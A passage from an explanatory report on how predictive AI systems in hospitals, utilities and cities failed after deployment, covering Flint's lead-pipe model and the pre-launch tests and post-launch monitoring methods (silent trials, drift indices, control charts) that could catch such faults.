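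The programme then made two kinds of visit, inspections and replacements. For about $250, a truck with a water jet and a vacuum hose could dig a small hole and expose the pipe. A replacement cost about $5,000, and digging up a safe pipe wasted $2,500. The researchers' method sends the inspection trucks to homes where the result would improve the model most, with predicted risks near 70%, and sends replacement crews to the homes with the highest risks. After each round, it updates the model with the new results.

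In a test on 1,606 homes, the model was right 91.6% of the time. Abernethy and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but they seem to have swapped the two. They say elsewhere that the model finds 97% of dangerous pipes, and their statement that it flagged 81% of homes fits only if the two rates are switched back. The model therefore missed about 3% of dangerous pipes and wrongly flagged about 27% of safe ones.

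### The hit rate before and after the city dropped the model

The Atlantic reported in January 2019 that the first programme had replaced pipes at 6,228 of the 8,833 homes it inspected, or about 70%. Some sources put its success rate at 80%, but the two figures appear to measure different things. By September 2017, Abernethy and colleagues had data on 6,506 homes, and crews had replaced pipes at 4,419 of them (68%). Replacement crews, however, found dangerous pipes at 81.2% of the homes they visited. The lower figure includes homes where test holes revealed safe pipes, and probably some homes still waiting for a replacement.

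The model accounts for only part of that success. Officials let the researchers choose many of the test holes, but the model had less influence on which homes got new pipes, because those decisions were more political. In a simulation, the full method raised the hit rate of replacement visits to 98% and lowered the cost of each replacement by about 11%. The simulation could include only homes that crews had already checked, so it has the same limitation as models of electricity theft. A second simulation covered the other homes but relied on guesses about what their pipes were made of.

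In 2018 a new contractor, the engineering company AECOM, took over and set the model aside. Crews dug at 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15%.

Some decline in the hit rate was likely, because earlier crews had already visited many of the homes most likely to have dangerous pipes. But in 2016 the researchers had estimated that the city needed to replace at least 20,600 pipes. If that was right, over 14,000 dangerous pipes remained among roughly 47,000 unchecked properties, and digging at random would have found one about 30% of the time. The estimate may well have been too high, since it relied partly on early digs at homes officials had chosen because they looked risky. Even so, a rate of 15% suggests that the new programme was searching in the wrong places.

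The 8,964 digs that found no lead cost about $22 million if each cost $2,500. This is an upper estimate because some may have been cheaper. Test holes at all 10,531 properties would have cost about $2.6 million. Families with lead pipes elsewhere in the city also had to wait longer.

### The case for checking every home

Flint's officials had good reasons to want to check every home. Residents had drunk contaminated water while authorities failed to protect them. A family whose neighbours get a new pipe may not accept a computer's prediction that its own pipe is safe, and a city that visits only some districts can appear to favour them.

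The predictions and inspections could also be wrong. If 10,000 homes have dangerous pipes, a model that misses 3% of them leaves 300 families with lead. A test hole shows the pipe at only one spot, and the material can change further along. The truck operators said 20% to 25% of attempts failed because the equipment could not dig through pavement.

These are strong arguments for checking every home eventually, but they don't justify ignoring the model when deciding which homes to check first. Crews could start with the highest-risk homes and then check the rest. Promising to check every home would answer much of the fairness objection, as long as the money lasted. If it ran out, the unchecked homes would be those least likely to have lead.

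Flint returned to the model under a 2019 settlement with residents' groups that had sued the city over its water. The city agreed to give priority to homes where the model predicted lead or galvanised steel. Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz, who helped create the model, founded BlueConduit, which sells such predictions to other cities. They therefore have a financial interest in the view that Flint did worse without the model, although the count of 1,567 successful digs doesn't depend on their predictions.

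### Weaker evidence from hospitals

There seems to be no well-documented case of hospital staff gaming a target tied to an AI model, as PG&E did by counting easy miles. The closest case above is Penda Health in Kenya, where clinical officers could compare their rates of unresolved red alerts with their peers'. That gave them a reason to write notes that avoided alerts, but the study does not show that they did.

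The effect of payment rules on recorded sepsis diagnoses shows that an incentive can distort a measure, but not that anyone tried to make a model look good. Hospitals publish much less about their internal targets than PG&E had to disclose to a federal judge, so gaming may be more common than the record shows.

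## Tests before launch that could have found these failures

In many of these cases, the software, data feed or threshold was already faulty on the first day, and fairly ordinary tests could have found the problem. PG&E and Flint were exceptions, because their problems lay outside the models.

### Tests on past records

The least expensive test is to run the model on an organisation's past records and compare its output with what happened. This shows how well the model ranks local patients, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and how many alerts a given threshold would produce. Such a test on the Swiss breast-screening data showed that the machines needed different thresholds.

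Chang and colleagues report that 71% of US hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy on local data in 2024, up from 63% a year earlier. The survey had no question about whether they had done so before launch.

Such a test should leave out data that arrived late or, as with Epic's first sepsis model, that reflect what clinicians already suspected.

Developers should also train on older years and test on the most recent ones. Mixing the years hides any change between them, as it did with the diagnosis codes in Boston. *From prediction to practice* describes a hospital model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI appointment. Its AUROC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a 13-month silent test on 5,882 later appointments. The model relied heavily on the recorded reason for the appointment. Staff gave no reason for about 13% to 15% of appointments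 between 2015 and 2019, but for only 5% to 6% by the time the hospital began acting on the predictions. A test on later years can reveal such a change only if it has already begun.

### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial replaces stored records with live ones. In outline, it has five steps:

1. The team fixes the model, the threshold and the definition of a true case, and writes down which results would justify a launch.
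2. The model receives live inputs from the feed it will use in production.
3. The software stores each score with the time it became available, and hides it from everyone who makes decisions.
4. Reviewers who have not seen the scores decide which cases were real, including among patients the model did not flag.
5. The team compares the scores with the reviewers' decisions and applies its stopping rule.

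The Toronto kidney trial followed much of this procedure. Kwong and colleagues had a separate research team record the predictions at the time of each clinic visit, while the doctors treated the infants as usual. The true cases were the children who eventually needed surgery. The researchers had set the threshold beforehand to aim for 90% sensitivity, because they considered a missed obstruction especially harmful. They don't describe a stopping rule.

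A simple rule might be to continue the test until there have been 100 true cases, and to launch only if the model caught at least 80 of them before clinicians acted. A model with a true sensitivity of 70% would pass about 2% of the time, and one with 85% about 93% of the time. The team can stop early if the model misses 21 cases, because it can then no longer pass. The rule also needs a limit on false alerts, since a model that flags everyone would catch all 100 cases.

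Human reviewers can also be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI and human staff extracted hospital quality measures from records. Nearly half of their disagreements were due to human error. It therefore makes sense to have someone re-examine the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the model, and to check some cases where both agreed to find errors that the model and the staff share.

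A team that repairs the model during the trial needs new patients for the next test. After correcting the image format, Kwong and colleagues retrained their model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys. The AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version. Sensitivity was at least 97%, but specificity was still just over 50%.

### What silent trials find and how often hospitals run them

*DEPLOYR* describes silent runs of 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on stored data, possibly because some items in the hospital's data warehouse were not available to the live system when it had to make a prediction. The paper recommends basing the final launch decision on the silent results.

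A silent trial also tests whether the whole system works. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe software for running silent trials in pathology. They used it at three institutions to test a model that looks for a lung cancer mutation in images of tissue slides. In such a trial, the software may fail to find an eligible patient, a slide may be missing, or a result may arrive too late to affect treatment. None of these faults would appear in a test on a prepared set of images.

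Published silent trials are still rare. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 from 16 countries. The trial reports gave more space to technical scores than to how people would use the tool.

The gap between testing and use seems widest for generative AI. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, found almost no prospective evaluations of it. Yet 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026). Hospitals could test an AI scribe silently by generating notes that no clinician sees and checking them for errors and omissions. This would reveal notes that describe examinations that never happened, but it wouldn't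 show how often tired doctors would sign them.

An international group called CANAIRI is writing guidance on silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals could also use them to choose thresholds, check fairness and involve patients. McCradden, who leads CANAIRI, told Adelaide University that the group would like silent trials to become mandatory.

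### Head-to-head tests with the old method

An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a model is better than what it replaces. Toronto could have run its beach model in the background for one summer while using the previous day's test to set the flags. The laboratory results would then have shown which method missed more unsafe days and which gave more false warnings.

Hospital tests should include a comparison with what clinicians already notice without the model. Comparisons between products would also help buyers, but *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* lists many eye-screening products that have no published comparison with a rival. For several of them, the strongest published evidence was a test on past images.

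A head-to-head test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. Comparing two demand forecasts during a mild winter would reveal little about which is better in a severe one.

### Replays of extreme days

Utilities can test how a demand-forecasting model handles rare conditions by replaying a past storm. They remove the storm from the training data, give the model the weather forecasts available at the time, and compare its predictions with actual demand. Using measured temperatures instead of forecasts would make the test too easy. If there were blackouts, the utility has to estimate what demand would have been without them, as ERCOT did for Winter Storm Uri.

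PJM had no record of extreme cold on a Christmas weekend, but it could have tested its model by moving the 2014 cold spell to Christmas in the inputs. The test could have shown staff how far the model lowered its demand forecast for the holiday, and prompted them to ask whether people would use less electricity in such cold. It could not have measured the forecast error, because nobody knows what demand would have been on that hypothetical day.

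### Deliberate faults in data feeds and backups

In a fault-injection test, engineers disrupt the system's inputs on purpose. They can delay a data feed, delete laboratory results, change a unit of measurement or disconnect a weather station. The system should then warn staff or switch to a safe alternative. It fails the test if it continues running and gives a plausible but wrong answer.

The University of Pennsylvania's cancer clinics could have removed the laboratory results from past patients' records and counted how many patients then fell below the 10% alert threshold. This test would have exposed the model's dependence on blood tests, even if nobody had foreseen a pandemic. For imaging models, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for stress tests with severe metal artefacts and anatomy unlike that in the training images.

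Backups also need testing before launch. The Idaho workbook by Jones and colleagues includes questions for utilities about whether operators can take over smoothly, what state the system returns to when its output is implausible, and whether an older system should keep running as a backup. Testing ERCOT's two backup models on earlier cold spells might have revealed their weakness before Winter Storm Elliott.

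Heavy use alone can also make a system fail. Penda's AI Consult became slow when many people used it at once, and engineers could have simulated that load. The main limit of all these tests is that engineers inject only the faults they think of.

### Trials with staff and staged launches

A usability trial tests the tool with the people who will use it. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which language models working alone identified the medical condition in 94.9% of test scenarios. When members of the public used the same models, they identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%. Clinicians would probably do better, but testing the models alone could not have shown how much accuracy would drop.

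Hospitals can also plant wrong suggestions in a usability trial and count how many of them staff reject, provided no real patient is affected. Such trials are usually too short to show how staff behave once they are used to a tool, and staff may be more careful when they know someone is watching.

After a usability trial, an organisation can launch at a few sites first. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends deciding explicitly at this point whether to expand, revise or stop. If the conditions for each choice aren't written beforehand, a sponsor can present almost any result as a reason to continue.

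If sites start using the software in random order, the launch becomes an experiment called a stepped-wedge trial. Sites that are still waiting serve as a comparison, so a general improvement in care is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the software. If randomisation isn't possible, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest alternatives such as comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold. With a threshold of 30%, patients scoring 29% and 31% should be much alike, but only those at 31% trigger an alert.

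### The missing test in each case

The table judges whether a test could have found the fault before launch, not whether the organisation would have acted on the result.

| Case | Test before the failure | Missing test | Could it have found the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Vendor's test, based on billing codes | Silent trial using only scores from before treatment orders | Yes |
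| Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020 | Validation on patients from before the pandemic | None that could include COVID-19 | No |
| Pennsylvania cancer model | Test on live data | Removal of laboratory results | Yes, the weakness but not its cause in 2020 |
| Thai eye screening | Accuracy on gradable images | Silent trial, then usability trial in clinics | Yes |
| PJM's forecast for Elliott | Everyday forecast accuracy | Replay of the 2014 cold spell | Partly |
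| ERCOT's holiday fault | Too little testing, by the supplier's account | Replay of the previous Christmas | Probably |
| Toronto's beach model | Supplier's average accuracy | One silent summer beside the old method | Yes |
| Ontario's AI scribes | Two recorded consultations | Minimum score for accuracy | The test had already found errors |
| Penda's slow responses | Earlier testing that missed the problem | Simulation of many simultaneous users | Yes |
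| Naturgy's theft model | Random sample of past inspections | Visits to randomly chosen customers | Yes |
| PG&E's tree work | None known for the work plan | Comparison of planned miles with the risk ranking | Yes |
| Flint's change of method | Model's accuracy on 1,606 homes | A first batch of digs with and without the model | Probably |

Several of these tests need only old data and a few weeks of an analyst's time.

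### What the rules require

In the US, FDA review applies to products that count as medical devices. The common 510(k) route does not require prospective tests on people. The FDA lets a maker file a "predetermined change control plan", which describes how the maker may later update a model. If a hospital runs a silent trial as research, its ethics board needs to decide whether the software is a medical device, since device status can bring further oversight.

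The EU's AI Act classes many medical AI products as high-risk. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's emphasis on documented plans for updates and continuing oversight. The Act's obligations take effect in stages, so which ones bind a buyer depends on the date and the kind of product.

In England, the DCB0160 standard requires health organisations to manage the clinical risks of the software they deploy and to document this in a safety case. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how a silent run of a chest X-ray model helped to prepare one, which was a sensible way to gather evidence.

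Rules for utilities cover accuracy less. The North American reliability standards that Jones and colleagues cite deal with matters such as cybersecurity and suppliers, and the questions that Jones and colleagues themselves pose about pilots and backups are voluntary. A utility could therefore meet those standards without ever testing its AI system on data from a past winter storm.

### Randomised trials or careful launches

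Researchers disagree about how much testing to demand beyond the legal minimum. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses whether sepsis software, like drugs, should need evidence of benefit from randomised trials. The case for randomisation is that a tool can look good without clearly improving care, as in the Nigerian clinics.

Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional randomised trials are poorly suited to AI. A trial typically takes a year or more, during which the vendor may replace the model, and the results may not hold at a hospital with different patients and routines. They prefer close monitoring, combined with trials that can add new versions of a model and drop old ones. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) proposes evaluating language models continuously as they change in use.

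Testing before launch can cause long delays. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes a stepped-wedge trial at 13 centres in Brazil. The researchers formally activated the trial in October 2024, but a year later only three centres were ready to enrol patients. Data collection began in January 2026, and the researchers expected to publish results by January 2027, so preparation took up 15 of the 27 months.

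But trials need not be slow. The second Penda trial enrolled 9,691 patients in about three months. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, found 86 randomised trials of clinical AI, so such trials are feasible. Of these, 81% reported positive primary results, though that share may be inflated if teams are less likely to publish disappointing trials.

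Enrolling enough patients is a harder problem. A trial needs about 3,200 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 8%. A hospital with 200 sepsis patients a year would need 32 years to run it alone.

The two sides partly agree. Fosset and colleagues still want trials before launch for new or high-risk models, and they acknowledge that monitoring without a comparison group can't show that the AI caused an improvement. It would be reasonable to require at least one randomised trial of any tool meant to change treatment, and a silent trial at each hospital that adopts it. The randomised trial would test whether acting on the predictions helps patients, and the silent trial would test whether the predictions are accurate at that hospital. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) also says that a successful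 silent trial doesn't justify a launch by itself, and calls for named people in charge and a way to return to the previous system.

### Small hospitals and utilities

Even a silent trial can be difficult for a small organisation. Chang and colleagues found that among US hospitals with predictive AI, 76% of those in larger systems had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap had widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%.

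Small hospitals also see fewer cases. The University of Michigan's hospital had about 55 sepsis cases a week in the 2021 validation, so it could have collected 100 cases in under two weeks. A hospital a twentieth of its size would need more than eight months. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a seven-day silent test for an updated sepsis model. In the smaller hospital, that test would cover about three cases, enough to check that the software runs but too few to measure the model's accuracy.

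Sharing the work of a silent trial would help. Software by Campanella and colleagues handles the parts that are the same everywhere, but each site still has to connect its own records. Small hospitals could also pool their results, as long as they check for differences between sites.

Utilities face similar shortages. Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*, surveyed about 110 people from grid operators, vendors and universities. Around 40% of operators already had machine-learning experts, and 65% of respondents named poor or badly linked data as a barrier. The paper recommends shared test facilities, so that operators could split the cost. These facilities would need realistic data, but only 30% of respondents supported sharing theirs, and half of those only if it was anonymised.

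## Monitoring after launch and who noticed each failure

Testing before launch cannot find a fault that develops a year later, so somebody has to notice it while people are relying on the system. The table shows who noticed the fault in eight of the cases above.

| Failure | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Google's mammography threshold in London | Researchers watching the recall rate | About two weeks |
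| ERCOT's double-counted holiday | Forecasting staff | About two weeks after the upgrade |
| Toronto's missed unsafe beach days | A swimmer from a water-quality group | A couple of weeks |
| Too many sepsis alerts in Michigan in 2020 | Nurses | Within a month of the first COVID-19 patient |
| Slow responses from AI Consult in Kenya | Penda staff watching clinicians work | About a month |
| Tree work on PG&E's lower-risk lines | Court-appointed monitor | Reported in the programme's second year |
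| Cancer patients no longer flagged in Pennsylvania | University researchers | Published more than a year later |
| Low accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model | Researchers at a customer's hospital | Published three years after release |

For the last two cases, the time is measured to publication, although the researchers knew sooner. The order still makes sense because staff see extra alerts and absurdly low forecasts while they work, whereas a patient whom the software wrongly ignored looks like any other patient. Toronto's missed days were noticed quickly because the city published laboratory results that contradicted the forecasts.

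Toronto had the data for an early alarm but no rule for using them. The health department could have decided to suspend the forecasts if the model missed at least five of the first ten unsafe days. The model missed 62% of unsafe days at Sunnyside, so it had about an 87% chance of failing this test, which would have taken roughly three weeks. A model that missed only 10% of unsafe days would fail about once in 600 summers. Both figures assume that the misses are independent. Isabel Fleisher did much the same thing with her spreadsheet.

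### How often an automated alarm came first

Nobody credits an automated alarm with discovering the failure in any of the eight cases. This is weak evidence against such alarms, because the failures that become public are mostly ones that no alarm caught. A hospital that gets a warning and quickly repairs a data feed has little reason to publish a paper about it.

Many organisations also had no monitoring that could have caught a failure. Ravi Parikh, who studied the Pennsylvania cancer model, told KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* that many institutions "are not routinely monitoring the performance" of their products. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, a chief medical informatics officer recalls that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital then began to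 check its models once a year. Most of the institutions in the study still used improvised methods. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that most US hospitals that monitored their AI in 2024 had no continuous check for drift.

A hospital that monitors a model can still choose the wrong metric. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), describes a model that predicts which heart failure patients will return to hospital. Its AUROC was above the usual standard, and the data science team had no complaint. An oversight committee then asked about the model's positive predictive value, which required no new software, and learned that the model was right less than half the time when it flagged a patient.

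### Detecting a change in the inputs

The quickest kind of monitoring compares recent inputs with older ones, which requires no knowledge of what happened to the patients. A common measure is the population stability index. Analysts sort the records into bins, such as age groups, and calculate

index = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

where *p* is a bin's share of the old records, *q* is its share of the new ones, and Σ means adding up the results for all bins. If 80% of patients used to be under 75 and 60% are now, the younger group contributes 0.20 × ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.058. The older group has grown from 20% to 40% and contributes −0.20 × ln(0.20/0.40) = 0.139. The index is 0.196.

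*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a guide for small and medium-sized companies, uses an alarm threshold of 0.25 as an example. At that threshold, the share of older patients could double without setting off the alarm; it would have to reach about 43%. Two changes from the hospital cases give even lower values.

| Change | Index |
|---|---|
| Older patients, from 20% to 40% (invented) | 0.196 |
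| Patients with a sepsis alert in 24 hospitals, from 9% to 21% | 0.119 |
| Cancer appointments without recent blood tests, from 17.7% to 24.1% | 0.025 |

The second change was part of the surge that led Michigan's nurses to complain. The third probably accounts for part of the Pennsylvania model's loss of sensitivity, yet its index is only a tenth of the example threshold. Finer bins could give higher values, but the index measures how many records move between bins. A small shift can matter a great deal if the model relies on that input and many patients score close to the alert threshold.

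The index also doesn't account for the number of records. With ten equal bins and 50 patients a week, chance alone would push it above 0.25 about once a month. A hospital that small would have to pool several weeks of data before calculating it.

Monitoring the inputs also cannot reveal a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of an outcome given those inputs. For example, the number of patients with a fever may stay the same while the usual cause changes to a virus.

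A single pixel means little, so analysts monitoring images have to decide what to compare. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, which combines the technical data stored with each X-ray, the model's predicted probabilities, and a compressed numerical summary of the image. CheXstray compares recent images with a reference set and merges the differences into one drift score. A new scanner should raise such a score within days, but the score can't show whether the model has started to miss disease.

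### Detecting a fall in accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the true outcome. A grid operator can check tomorrow's demand forecast by tomorrow night. The Pennsylvania model predicts death within 180 days, so nobody can fully judge January's predictions until July. Treatment can also prevent the predicted event, which makes a useful model look less accurate.

The number of cases limits the speed too. Suppose a hospital has 10 sepsis cases a week and its model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 70%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. It needs

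*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1]² ≈ 109 cases.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.842 from the 80% chance. At 10 cases a week, this takes 11 weeks, during which the model misses about 11 more patients than it would have before the drop. The University of Michigan's hospital, with about 55 cases a week, would need two weeks. To detect a smaller drop, from 80% to 75%, the first hospital would need about 420 cases, which would take most of a year.

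Hospitals usually want to check every week instead of waiting for a fixed number of cases, and control charts suit this. A control chart plots a measure over time with limits for its normal variation, often three standard deviations either side of the average. With 10 cases a week and a true sensitivity of 80%, the lower limit is about 42%, so the alarm goes off when the model catches four cases or fewer. A model whose sensitivity has fallen to 70% catches that few in only about one week in 21. The chart is much better at detecting a sudden collapse, such as one caused by a broken laboratory feed.

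A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at showing small, lasting changes because it adds up the deviations. In the same hospital, it could use the rule

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + misses this week − 2.5).

At the normal rate of two misses a week, the CUSUM's running total keeps falling back towards zero. At three misses a week, it rises by half a point a week on average until it crosses a limit and sets off the alarm. If the limit gives about as many false alarms as the simple chart, the CUSUM will typically detect the drop in roughly half the time the simple chart takes. *FAMOS* lists several proposals to use CUSUM charts for clinical AI, but only a few reports of monitoring systems in operation.

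Accuracy also varies when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed at about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. An alarm set at 0.68 could have gone off without any lasting decline in performance.

Hospitals can get outcomes sooner by asking the clinicians who use the model. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software that lets them agree or disagree with each result, correct it, or report a poor image. The software then tracks accuracy and calibration by age, sex, ethnicity and the way staff took the image. This takes little time, but clinicians see the model's answer first and may accept some of its errors. If a model is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and clinicians accept half of those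 errors, the hospital will record an accuracy of 95% instead of 90%. Having clinicians read a sample of cases without the model would correct for this.

Such feedback also needs to include patients whom the model did not flag, or the hospital cannot calculate sensitivity.

### False alarms about the model

Monitoring can produce too many alerts, just as sepsis models do. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will go off two or three times a year for a model that works perfectly. A hospital that runs this test on 20 models will get about one false alarm a week, and its analysts may start to ignore the alerts.

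Testing more inputs produces more false alarms. The Mayo Clinic's Control Tower model, described below, has 126 inputs. If analysts test each of them at the 5% level, about six will appear to have changed even if none has. A stricter threshold reduces these false alarms but delays the detection of real faults. With very large samples, such as tens of thousands of predictions a day, a test can also find a statistically significant change that is too small to matter.

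It helps to rank alarms by how much the model relies on the input involved, and to ask for a second check before anyone takes the model out of use. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much work an investigation takes and how much harm a missed fault could do. A false alarm that takes an analyst ten minutes to investigate does little harm, but one that leads staff to switch off a useful model could harm patients.

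### Five models that check another

Drift statistics describe groups of patients, but a radiologist would also like to know whether to trust the software on the scan in front of them. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Stanford University for software that detects bleeding in the brain. The researchers trained five additional models of different designs to do the same task. For each scan, the percentage of the five that agree with the main software indicates how far the radiologist should trust its answer. The method doesn't need access to the main software's code, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

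In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy when the main software had reported a bleed, regardless of how common bleeds were. When the software had reported no bleed and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit.

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 1,000 scans, 2% of which show a bleed. Suppose also that low agreement triggers a warning for 80% of the detector's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones.

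| | Detector reports a bleed | Detector reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 18 | 931 |
| Wrong answers | 49 | 2 |
| Correct warnings | 39 | 1 or 2 |
| False warnings | 1 | 47 |

Nearly every warning in the first column is correct, but in the second, the radiologist has to re-examine almost 50 scans to find one or two missed bleeds. A hospital might still accept this considerable extra work for something as dangerous as a brain bleed.

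Four or five additional models worked best. Most of the method's errors involved very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, which radiologists also find difficult. That seriously limits its value as a second opinion. Performance also differed by sex, age and race, and each new use needs its own labelled training images. The additional models could also do worse on a new scanner, so more disagreement would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't show which software had got worse.

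### Mayo Clinic's Control Tower

The most detailed account of monitoring in daily use comes from the Mayo Clinic. Its Control Tower model predicts which patients at two hospitals in Rochester, Minnesota, will need palliative care. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe the software their team built to monitor the model.

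The monitoring software compares data from the last two weeks with the training data. It shows the distribution of the risk scores, each of the 126 inputs, the share of missing values and the number of predictions per day. Analysts can sort the inputs by how much they have changed and see how much the model relies on each one. A day with zero predictions usually means part of the data pipeline has broken.

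Four members of the data science team took turns checking the screens, a month at a time. They checked on Mondays, to catch problems from the weekend, and on Thursdays, to leave time for repairs before the next weekend. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong, which adds up to 9 to 17 hours a year. Building the software took six months. The person who had developed the model was not on the rota, because their job was to retrain it if necessary.

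The clearest success involved tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage. The team noticed that these tests seemed to be gradually disappearing from the data. Doctors were still ordering them, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was absent from the training data. The team linked the new code to the old input, and a log entry from July 2021 records the repair. The change of diagnosis codes in the Boston records caused the same kind of fault, but here staff found it while the model was in use. This case is also a good argument against automatic retraining, which could have taught the model to treat a missing troponin result as information about the patient.

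A sample of 14 log entries from 2019 to 2023 also includes more ordinary problems, such as server reboots, a changed security certificate and a nightly database update that ran late. Software updates repeatedly caused faults. In November 2022, for instance, a change to the database of diagnosis codes broke one of the model's queries. The sample can't show how often each kind of fault occurred, but it suggests that a hospital needs to check whether the model is running before looking for subtle drift.

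When something went wrong, clinicians got a colour-coded message. Yellow meant the scores might be out of date and clinicians should use their discretion, and red meant they should not use the tool. Repairs sometimes took up to a week during the pandemic, when the hospital had put computing staff on leave. The analysts also had to agree on what counted as a problem, since one might ignore a 5% shift in an input that another considered urgent. They settled such questions by email.

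The team never measured the model's accuracy in this way, because doing so required a separate data feed showing which patients received palliative care, and other projects took priority. The analysts watched the risk scores instead. Faust and colleagues consider the scores stable because the average rose by only 0.005% a day. If that means percentage points, the rise over two years is about 3.7 points, which is not obviously small for a model that gives most patients a score near zero. If it means 0.005% of the previous day's average, the rise is trivial. Either way, the predictions could have become less accurate while the scores stayed stable.

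### Who does the work and who pays for it

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader framework that Stanford Health Care uses to check whether an AI system is running properly, whether its output is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. A written plan for each system specifies the measures, the review dates, the person responsible and what that person should do if a measure changes. Toronto's beach project had daily measurements but apparently no equivalent person responsible or planned response to a change.

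The framework also covers when a hospital should stop using a system. Accuracy alone isn't enough to decide this, because doctors may ignore a model whose accuracy hasn't dropped, and the hospital then pays to maintain it without any benefit.

Keyes and colleagues name cost as an obstacle for health systems with limited resources. One of them, Nigam Shah, posed a hypothetical to KFF Health News: "if it increases the cost of care by 20%, is that viable". Control Tower's routine checks were cheap, but they covered one model and left out the most expensive part, finding out what happened to the patients. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement says most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, and recommends concentrating on the tools that could do the most harm. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) aims to automate AI monitoring across its whole health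 system.

Generative AI is harder to monitor because its output is text. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a system that combines clinicians' feedback, technical checks and cost tracking for an AI agent inside the health record. It also cites a project that monitored AI scribes across 20 providers and 8,527 patient visits. That project tracked documentation time and burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A hospital with the same measures could see that a scribe saves time every month but miss that its notes include physical examinations that never happened.

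### Duties after launch

One review found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after launch. Makers may monitor their products without such a plan, but hospitals can't count on them to do so.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems responsible for monitoring them once they are on the market. For medical products, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests tracking measures including input drift, missed cases and how often doctors override the software. It also recommends using purchase contracts to divide duties between the provider and the hospital.

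That division matters because neither side has all the information. A vendor knows which version each customer is running and could compare results across hundreds of hospitals, but it often doesn't know what happened to the patients. A hospital knows its own patients' outcomes but not whether other hospitals have the same problem. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) says that separate stores of data like these may limit monitoring across organisations. It also says that complaints and reports of serious harm are not enough on their own for generative AI.

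Fang and colleagues want US policymakers to consider making monitoring a condition for vendors, overseen by a professional body such as the American College of Radiology. They invented one of the methods such a rule would favour, but they are right about black-box products, since a hospital can't inspect a model that the vendor keeps secret. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* also argues that FDA review before sale is not enough, because some devices behave unpredictably only once they are in use. It warns that broad rules could delay useful products, so it proposes cheap surveillance of selected ones.

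### Reports of AI errors

Reports from clinicians can reveal faults that no statistic covers, such as a note about the wrong patient. In 2026 ECRI, a US patient safety non-profit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect AI errors and near misses. The network has taken confidential reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they identify a hazard.

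ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

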